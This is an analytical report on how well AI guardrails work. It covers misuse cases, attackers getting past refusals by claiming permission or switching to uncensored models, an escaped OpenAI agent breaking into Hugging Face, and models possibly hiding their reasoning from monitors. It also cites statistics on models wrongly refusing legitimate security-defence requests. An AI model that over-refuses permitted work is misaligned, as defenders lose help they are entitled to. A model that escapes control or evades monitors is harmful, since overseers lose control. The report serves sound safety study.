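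Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT declined. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), this operator's activity wasn't limited to one AI model, and attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The refusal kept ChatGPT from helping with this plan, but the plan may have gone ahead without it.

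In another case, Cisco Talos could follow what an attacker did after a model refused to help him. The Spanish-speaking attacker wanted an AI agent to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a lot of time trying to persuade the model, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent went on to copy an application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The refusal delayed him, as defenders of guardrails would predict, but it had little other effect because an easier option was available.

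Refusals are even less effective when the requested text is harmless. The Iranian operation that CNA describes used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. Real media outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, under seven invented bylines. Journalists ask for the same editing every day, and the deception was about who was asking. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI banned the accounts in both operations, but could do so only after working out who was behind them.

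OpenAI rated the Russian campaign the most influential it had disrupted, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. But it couldn't confirm everything in the operators' internal reports, and found that the operators had asked its models to look for incidents they could take credit for. So even when logs accurately record an attacker's requests, the attacker's own account of the results may be wrong.

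### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Some of the most serious failures involve no attacker. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a model correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

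The statement appeared on the day that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation, and that nobody intervened even though OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safety measures.

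These claims come from opposing parties that each picked their own figures, but both counts can be true. A system can recognise danger hundreds of times, recommend help over a hundred times, and still give harmful answers in between, a failure that testing single replies would not reveal.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

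The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI wrote the tests, defined the desired behaviour and did the scoring. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than the remaining 9%, because OpenAI selected hard cases. Still, it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

### Defenders whom guardrails blocked

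In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The company's security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

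The team switched to running the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face reports that AI still let the team do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The intruder was an OpenAI system that had escaped from a test run with its guardrails deliberately removed, so the break-in is not evidence that guardrails failed.

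*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests, all with a legitimate purpose, from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused most often on tasks that matter in an emergency, such as making a system harder to attack (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%). They never refused to read ordinary logs. These rates include vague answers that avoided practical detail as well as outright refusals.

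The models refused students more often when they explained that they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. To check whether students gave such explanations mainly when their requests sounded dangerous, Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. Judging by the overall rates, only a little over a hundred requests contained such a claim, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

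Talos found almost the opposite. Attackers who simply claimed to have permission usually got what they wanted. The models differ in age by up to two years, and developers may have made newer ones more likely to accept professionals' claims. The students' requests were also single messages, whereas the attackers could argue, rephrase and start again. Selection probably explains part of the gap too, because Talos saw people who had kept going until they had something to expose. In both sets of records, though, the models responded to a claim they could not check. Because accepting such claims lets liars through and rejecting them turns away honest defenders, some companies verify professionals separately.

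Wrong refusals can also hurt defenders more than attackers. A defender whose employer permits only approved services may have no alternative, while an attacker can switch to an uncensored model, as the Spanish-speaking attacker did. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as companies hand security work to AI agents, because an agent may leave a task undone after a refusal, whereas a person can rephrase the question.

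### Grok and protections left weak by choice

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. A plain request was usually enough, without a jailbreak. Grok's developer, then called xAI, had marketed it as less restricted than its rivals and had offered a "spicy" setting for suggestive images since the previous summer.

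Because the pictures were public, outsiders could estimate the total instead of relying, as they usually must, on the company's detections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that around three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The figures depend on how the group defined a sexualised image, but no plausible definition would make the number small.

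X first limited Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026, with regulators in several countries investigating, it said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X announced this restriction within weeks, which suggests that the main obstacle had been unwillingness rather than technical difficulty. The case is therefore better evidence that the public depends on each company to choose to build guardrails, and on outsiders to check them, than of how well a serious guardrail works. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it still produced sexualised pictures in response to most of their requests.

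## Whether confidence in guardrails exceeds the evidence

People are overconfident in guardrails only if they expect them to work better than tests and misuse records show they do. Researchers have hardly measured those expectations, and none of the large surveys about AI in 2025 and 2026 seems to have asked how well people think a chatbot's guardrails work. The clearest overconfidence on record is among researchers who published defences that others later broke. The evidence about the public, buyers and lawmakers is indirect and inconclusive.

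### What would count as overconfidence

Suppose that someone believes guardrails stop a share b of attempts at misuse, and that they really stop a share a. Then

overconfidence = b − a

and the charge holds if the result is above zero. Both numbers have to refer to the same attackers and the same kind of attempt, or the comparison means nothing.

Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Every model proved vulnerable, and the testers identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each of those was one successful attempt, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. A buyer who thought that guardrails stop 95% of attempts would have been slightly too pessimistic about this test. But he would have been badly overconfident if he concluded that a determined attacker would fail, because the testers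 found weaknesses in all the models. A useful survey question would have to specify who is attacking and how often they may try.

Actions can also reveal beliefs. A company that stops checking a chatbot's answers after it buys a filter probably trusts the filter, regardless of what its managers say in a survey.

### The public

People doubt AI's safety more than its usefulness. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. On average, 65% agreed that AI systems have the technical ability to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% agreed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound. Both figures include people who agreed only "somewhat". In the 17 countries with earlier data, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% in 2022 to 62% in 2024. The university led the survey, but KPMG advises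 clients on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that online samples like this one can overrepresent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies.

The question closest to guardrails in the same survey was about safeguards. In China, 69% of people believe that current safeguards are sufficient (KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot*, 2025), compared with 29% in the US (KPMG, *US summary report*, 2025) and 23% in New Zealand (KPMG, *New Zealand snapshot*, 2025). But "safeguards" here covers more than filters and refusals. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, report that 30% of Australians think current laws, regulation and safeguards make AI use safe. People who agree may be thinking of the law, a company's filters, or nothing in particular. Only 6% of New Zealanders were aware of AI regulations and policies in their own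 country, compared with 49% of people in China, so many of the answers probably express a general feeling about institutions.

Americans also have little confidence in AI companies. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that doesn't sell AI products, asked 5,119 US adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten were not confident, and The Next Web (2026) gives the exact share as 59%. People who use AI every day may be more trusting. When Just Capital (2026), which sells companies data on how they meet public expectations, asked 1,000 US adults who should oversee AI, 18% of all respondents chose an industry coalition, compared with 29% of daily users.

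Other surveys cover related topics but don't measure confidence in guardrails. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll by the non-profit Fathom, in which "guardrails" means public oversight of AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) examines how much moderation of AI output Germans and Americans want, not how much they think they get.

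General distrust counts against one version of the charge, that guardrails have made the public comfortable with AI, but it is much weaker evidence of what people expect from the guardrails themselves. A mother may distrust OpenAI over jobs and privacy and still assume that ChatGPT would never discuss suicide methods with her son. An engineer who trusts Anthropic completely may also expect its filters to miss some harmful content.

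Distrust doesn't necessarily make people careful either. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American and British users, 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident, although 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots. F-Secure sells security software to consumers, so it benefits from showing that they need help. But the Melbourne survey found something similar. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Both findings are about checking accuracy, and they don't show whether people think a chatbot would help someone carry out a bombing.

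Overconfidence in guardrails would probably harm ordinary users most in personal conversations. One in ten US adults in Pew's survey used chatbots for emotional support, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Pew's published results don't show how many people wrongly assume that the safeguards are equally reliable throughout.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) showed people different ways a chatbot might handle a request, from full compliance to a flat refusal, and asked for their reactions. The chatbot's response explained about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. People seem to base their idea of what a chatbot should do largely on what they see it do. If they judge its reliability in the same way, a few visible refusals could give them more confidence than those refusals justify. The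 experiment didn't test this, and it remains unproven that the public is overconfident in guardrails.

### Organisations that buy AI

Another problem is that most surveys of buyers come from companies with something to sell. A security vendor benefits when its customers feel unprepared, so we should expect its surveys to exaggerate both security gaps and customers' worries.

Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 57% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models, had no safety guardrails configured. The figure is based on recorded settings, which are harder to bias than opinions. According to Woo's *2026 State of AI Security* (2026), the data came from Orca's own security platform in the second quarter of 2026 and covered more than 1,200 organisations, only some of which would use Bedrock.

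An organisation that leaves the optional filter off still has whatever refusal training the model came with, so the 57% could include many that trust that training too much. It could also include organisations that screen traffic with another product, use the model only to sort invoices, or never thought about filtering. Orca's figure shows that many organisations leave the filter off, but only interviews could show whether false confidence is the reason.

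Some organisations rely on something even weaker than a filter. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), published by the security company Netskope, found that 31% of respondents enforced AI security mainly through written policies and employees' compliance with them. If these organisations are overconfident, they are overconfident in their staff rather than in guardrails. Another 11% had nothing in place, and only 23% said they enforced AI security at the point of action.

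Security professionals mostly sound worried. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey of 1,042 professionals, published by the vendor Check Point, in which 26% said their systems were ready for AI or needed only minor changes. In Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, another vendor's survey, 61% of security leaders named exposure of sensitive data among their greatest concerns, and 51% named misuse of AI tools.

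McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds said that security and risk concerns were the main barrier to using AI agents more widely, which suggests concern rather than complacency. McKinsey, which sells advice on these problems, also reports falling confidence in how organisations respond to AI incidents, but only about 8% of the organisations, or roughly 40, had experienced one. The "almost 60 percent" with doubts about the response also includes those who rated it "satisfactory".

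The best sign of misplaced confidence is a disagreement between leaders and practitioners. SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, found that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, while practitioners disagreed. Practitioners have had more chances to see AI fail. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, 63% of them had found significant shortcomings in AI tools for detecting and responding to threats. If leaders are wrong about whether a programme exists, they may well also trust filters that their staff know are unreliable. This is a guess, however, because SANS asked about governance rather than filters.

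These surveys also miss small businesses that have no security staff to answer them, such as a garden-supplies shop that rents a chatbot. These buyers may be the most likely to assume that the AI company has taken care of everything.

### Policymakers

No comparable survey of lawmakers or officials seems to exist, so we have to infer their beliefs from what they do. Several government bodies don't assume that guardrails work. The GAO had investigators try to get past them, AISI has a team whose job is to break them, and NIST has said that no finite set of them can withstand every attack.

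Knowing about a weakness doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Raconteur points out that AISI's findings and guidance are not binding, and that the UK has no single law on AI. This could reflect false confidence, but legislators may instead have other priorities, or think that regulation would cost more than it saves. The charge of false confidence doesn't hold for the technical agencies, and nobody has the evidence to say whether it holds for the politicians above them.

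### What developers say in public

A developer's claim about its guardrails is most useful if it gives how often they miss harmful requests and block harmless ones, how much effort skilled people needed to defeat them, and which failures are already known. Some technical documents do this well, such as the papers by Anthropic's researchers on their filters. OpenAI has published a refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra and the chip time it spent searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but a customer can't work out from either figure how much effort an attacker would need.

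Statements for a wider audience can be much vaguer. In the New York Times article that The Indian Express carried, an Anthropic spokesperson described Claude as having "strong protections that consist of many layers". The quotation doesn't include an error rate, an account of what it takes to get through the layers, or an example of anyone doing so, though the company's own papers contain all three. Even a short press quotation has room for a detail such as "skilled testers have needed about 30 hours". This contrast comes from a handful of documents by two companies, so it doesn't show how the industry usually writes launch posts.

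Defenders of the companies reply that nobody is hiding the limits of guardrails. Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon told the New York Times that "everyone in the field recognizes that guardrails remain a challenge", and OpenAI and Anthropic state in their documents that no single protection is enough. This is good evidence that developers don't believe guardrails are perfect, but weaker evidence about what customers believe, since few of them read technical papers.

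Developers can also know that guardrails fail in general and still overrate a particular one. Most of the 12 published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked had looked almost unbreakable in their original tests, and most failed badly against adaptive attacks. The gap between expected and measured performance was large and in the direction critics allege. The mistake was to read the original figures, or let others read them, as predictions about attackers who adapt. Published scores can also mislead buyers when a filter was trained on the test prompts.

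### Whether a model can judge harm without context

Some critics think people expect the wrong thing from guardrails. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell misuse from ordinary use. Like many honest work emails, a phishing email has a link to click before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link. The model never sees that page, so it could be sure of never writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

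They find the same problem elsewhere. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology. A propagandist can request accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Neither needs a jailbreak, so training the model to resist jailbreaks wouldn't help. The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs exploited the same gap by claiming to own the equipment.

A simple rule shows how far the argument reaches. Suppose that a share m of the people who type a particular request are malicious, that answering one of them does harm worth H on average, and that refusing an honest person costs C. If both kinds of people type the same words, the model has to treat them alike, and refusing is worthwhile only when

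m × H > (1 − m) × C

If one sender in 10,000 is malicious and a wrongful refusal costs a dollar, refusing is worthwhile only when the average harm from helping a malicious sender exceeds about $10,000. A single phishing email presumably does much less harm than that, while detailed help with a nerve agent could do far more. These numbers are invented, but the comparison may help explain why missing context can make a guardrail nearly useless for email and leave it valuable for weapons.

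Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader's comment, because a model can't tell whether the person shown consented. They still think refusing all nude images is a reasonable tradeoff, since C is small. They also say that aligning models has some use, and they favour monitoring accounts, because an analyst who looks at hundreds of requests has far more context than a model looking at one. Companies already do this, and monitoring exposed the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

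Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering also assesses a system in its context of use, such as the road layout, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car, while work on advanced AI typically looks at factors beyond any specific application.

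The essay provides weaker evidence about what people believe. Narayanan and Kapoor call the mistaken assumption "pervasive", and point to companies that invest heavily in red-teaming and to policymakers who look for a threshold of training computation above which a model is risky enough to justify intervention. But a company may red-team its own model because it expects to find weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor also say the assumption would be convenient for everyone if it were true, because companies could declare a model safe and liability would be simple. That gives people a motive for overconfidence, but it doesn't show that they are overconfident.

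### Safety scores that rise with ability

A buyer could also become overconfident by relying on the wrong score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined results from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they compared how the models ranked on ability and on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that runs from −100% (opposite order) to 100% (same order).

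Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked models' general ability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore raise its score by building a bigger model and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and think it can happen without intent to deceive.

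On three sets of jailbreaks, by contrast, the correlations with capability were between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to break. One set was a fixed collection of 1,405 jailbreaks written by people. The language robustness tests that did track capability were older, and they alter a sentence with typos or paraphrases or use questions that fooled earlier models. The paper therefore gives no reason to dismiss a good jailbreak score as a mere reflection of general capability.

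Combining the two kinds of score can hide a decline in guardrails. If a new model improves from 60 to 80 on truthfulness but slips from 70 to 66 on resistance to jailbreaks, its average "safety score" rises from 65 to 73 even though its guardrails have got worse. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier and didn't study buyers, so they show how a customer could be misled but not how many have been.

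### Guardrails in place of other precautions

Overconfidence does the most damage when it leads people to drop protections that worked. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski make this argument to privacy professionals in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They write that data scientists work under time pressure and filters are quick to add, so a filter often becomes the main protection when it should be a backup. But a chatbot can give misleading medical advice or discriminate against an applicant without using any word a filter would catch. They warn that a company whose safety strategy consists only of guardrails "may just be managing appearances".

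Whether a filter makes a company less safe depends on what it replaces. Suppose that human reviewers catch 60 of every 100 harmful answers and that a filter would catch 50. If the company adds the filter and keeps the reviewers, 20 harmful answers get through, assuming the filter and the reviewers make mistakes independently. If it dismisses the reviewers, 50 get through, compared with 40 when it had only the reviewers, even though the filter works as advertised.

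Burt and colleagues offer no survey or case to show how often this happens. All three work at Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, and their picture of guardrails as mostly simple word filters is out of date for the best systems. The little evidence available doesn't suggest wholesale replacement. *The governance gap*, a survey of technical decision makers by the investment firm Georgian, found that most used around three kinds of guardrail. The most common, used by 75%, was requiring a person to approve the AI's action, while only 29% enforced formal policies automatically in software. The firm didn't report whether people review the actions carefully or approve them by habit.

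Warnings about false security can also do harm. In the example above, a company that removes its filters after hearing they are worthless goes from 20 harmful answers back to 40. Anthropic's filters stopped most of the machine-written jailbreaks that got past safety training alone, and a customer who gave up that protection because it isn't perfect would be making a mistake. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings have this effect, and the 57% of Bedrock users without guardrails could have many different reasons.

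Most of the critics don't recommend removing guardrails. Burt and colleagues call them useful, and advise governance teams to ask which risks they leave uncovered, how consistently they work, what evidence supports them and what happens when they fail. A buyer who gets good answers might reasonably trust the guardrail more.

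## Proposals for stronger assurance

Some proposals would make guardrails harder to beat, and others would give people better evidence of how hard they are to beat now. Either the guardrails or the evidence can improve without the other. A company could install a much better filter without publishing anything that helps buyers judge it, or show through honest testing that its filter is poor without improving it.

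Much of the work on evidence borrows from older industries the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about safety cases for advanced AI as still young. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. In the simpler kind, the developer argues that the model couldn't give much harmful help even if it tried. Once tests show that it could, the developer has to argue that the model's guardrails reduce the danger enough, which is much harder.

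### Five steps for testing guardrails

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, recommends that developers first write down what their guardrails must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. They should then list the guardrails they plan to use, including measures that deny some people access and measures that keep the other guardrails working over time. Next, they should collect evidence from red-teaming, benchmarks or automated attacks, and have outsiders either gather or check it. Because people will find new jailbreaks after the release, developers should also plan when to test again. Finally, they should decide whether all this is enough and write down why. The institute sees value in showing this reasoning to outsiders and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

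A company should set its requirement before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose one that it has already met. AISI's sample requirement, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model, is so broad that no useful general-purpose model is likely to meet it if it is taken literally. A company could test a narrower claim, for example that an untrained person who spends a month trying will get fewer than one in ten of the answers they need.

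The principles don't include a pass mark. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later article from the AI Security Institute, says developers still need to know what to measure and what result is good enough for a given level of risk.

### From red-team effort to estimated risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary company to show how test results could answer that question. Without guardrails, the company's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company wants to show that guardrails keep the expected harm below a limit. A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on a serious attempt.

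Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a person would need. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, in any order and any wording, using the internet and money to buy jailbreaks. The company grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's. It also records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after a given amount of work.

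Account bans would disrupt this test by leaving testers less time to look for jailbreaks. The company therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when the system would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

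The combined results give E(r), the time an attacker must spend on beating the guardrails to get r requests answered. If he makes Q requests a day, the same r requests would take r/Q days on an unguarded model. The guardrails delay his progress:

chance of success with guardrails after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without guardrails after r/Q days

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker's project needs 60 answers from a model, at two a day. With an unguarded model, he has a 20% chance of success after 30 days. If beating the guardrails takes another 40 days of work, he reaches 20% only after 70 days.

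Many people would give up before then. The company's experts estimate how many people a year make an attempt (a), how much damage a success does on average (D), how likely an attempt is to succeed after t days (p(t)), and how the time that people are willing to spend varies (f(t)). The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The company calculates R with the guarded assistant available, calculates it again for a world without the assistant, and subtracts. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, which the company compares with its limit.

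After release, the company keeps a red team attacking the assistant. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the company promises to reduce it within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the guardrails useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers with a working jailbreak still needed time for the rest of the project.

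Clymer and colleagues arrange all this as a tree of claims with evidence under each, which makes the weak points easy to find. Many of these have only "expert assessment" as evidence, including most of the numbers in the formula and the claim that the harmful requests are representative. The researchers call the formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which would be wrong if a chatbot also gave someone the idea. The researchers admit that some of the formula's assumptions are false, but think a company can choose its figures so that any error overstates the danger. Doing this at every step, however, may raise alarms about products that are safe enough.

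The method best suits slow projects, such as making a pathogen. Clymer and colleagues say the method is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle harm that comes quickly. The GAO's investigators got their attack plans in less than 12 hours, so a one-month deadline for repairs might come too late for such attacks.

### A worked example with invented numbers

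Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a chatbot. If its guardrails take ten minutes to defeat, 600 of them persist until they succeed, and if the guardrails take seven hours, 50 do. The stronger guardrails therefore keep 550 more people from getting the chatbot's help. AISI reported the two times for its experts, but the numbers of people are invented.

How many attacks this prevents depends on uplift. Suppose one person in 100 would succeed without the chatbot (another invented figure). The table uses the uplift estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 1.4 times, and the two ends of its interval. Those figures don't apply to real attacks, but they show how much uncertainty even a large trial can leave.

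| Chance of success with the chatbot, compared with 1% without it | Extra successes if 600 people get help | Extra successes if 50 people get help | Attacks prevented by the stronger guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | −1.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.62 times | 9.7 | 0.8 | 8.9 |

The stronger guardrails cut the number of people who get help by a factor of 12 in every row, but their effect on attacks differs. In the top row, the chatbot misleads its users so badly that fewer of them succeed than would without it, so keeping attackers away from it does harm. In the bottom row, the guardrails prevent nearly nine attacks. A company could therefore perfectly measure the drop in people who get help and still not know whether it had prevented any attacks.

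The gain also shrinks if people can get the same help elsewhere. Say that a rival chatbot is equally capable but takes only ten minutes to defeat, and that a share s of the 550 people who gave up switch to it. Then

people kept from getting help = 550 × (1 − s)

If four in five switch, the number of people the stronger guardrails keep from getting help falls from 550 to 110, and the number of attacks prevented in the middle row falls from 2.2 to about 0.4. If everyone switches, both numbers fall to zero.

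A rival with weak safeguards can make a company's own safety case look better. If the company includes the rival in its picture of the world without its own assistant, the risk in that world is already high, so the assistant seems to add little risk.

### A minimum standard and fuller reporting

In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard to deal with weak rivals. The standard lists common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. Timm and colleagues say no known or easily discovered version of these techniques or combinations should reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass casualties or cyberattacks.

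Failing the standard is strong evidence that a developer has neglected defences that competitors already use, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety because the standard covers only fixed attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI itself describes the leaderboard as a floor.

Developers may also train their models against a public list of attacks. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the standard, and the techniques combine in too many ways for developers to cover each combination separately. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. This would put some pressure on the weakest developers but do little about open-weight models, whose guardrails users can remove.

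One result per model can be misleading too. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report separately on each major way they offer a model, because guardrails may differ between platforms and account types. Cisco's results for Grok support this recommendation, since turning reasoning off doubled the success rate of multi-turn attacks. GovAI also recommends that companies publish false positive rates and report how capable the model remains after someone bypasses its guardrails. It adds that current evaluations mostly test the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

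OpenAI uses the term "safety case" for a different problem. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include isolating models during training, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises a serious alert.

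These guidelines cover training, not use by customers, and are meant to prevent incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A buyer couldn't learn from them how easily a person can talk ChatGPT into helping with a bomb. OpenAI also treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. The reviews assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so they could also cover guardrails against misuse. OpenAI's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's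 board may oversee them, but neither is an outside check.

### Layers that miss different attacks

Developers need both better evidence and better protection against attacks. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's hidden reasoning and internal activity as well as filtering prompts and answers. These checks use different information. If a model encodes its answer, for example, a text filter may be unable to interpret it, but the preceding reasoning may reveal what the model is about to do.

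Two layers are only as good together as the second one is against attacks that have already fooled the first:

share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

A buyer needs to know how often a filter misses attacks that got past the other protections, more than each filter's separate score. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second layer misses 60% of the attacks the first missed, 6% get through. When Anthropic replayed its testers' prompts, adding an output filter reduced successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so the filter missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the other protections.

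Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend not showing a model's reasoning to automated graders during training.

Extra layers can also block more requests from honest users, because a harmless request has to pass every layer. Three layers that each block 0.5% of harmless requests could together block up to 1.5%. Each layer also needs computing power. OpenAI monitors the tool use of its most capable models with a check at every token and automated investigators for anything suspicious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. A company with a popular chatbot might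 be reluctant to add that much computing to every conversation, although Anthropic's filters, which need less, suggest that it may not have to.

### Account monitoring and rapid repair

Monitoring puts persistent attackers at risk of losing their accounts. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company suspends, then warns, then bans a user who keeps making suspicious requests. In serious cases, a person reviews the records and reports the user to the authorities. In practice, monitoring has caught misuse, but sometimes late, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

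Repairing jailbreaks quickly makes each one less valuable. The imaginary company retrains its assistant and its filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. It pays people who report new ones, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. Its experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If they are right, and the company repairs each universal jailbreak within a day, a novice who needs 60 answers has to find 20 jailbreaks.

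That may be optimistic, because an attacker could ask many of the 60 questions on the first day and save the answers. Some questions would have to wait because they depend on how earlier steps went, but the attacker might still need far fewer than 20 jailbreaks.

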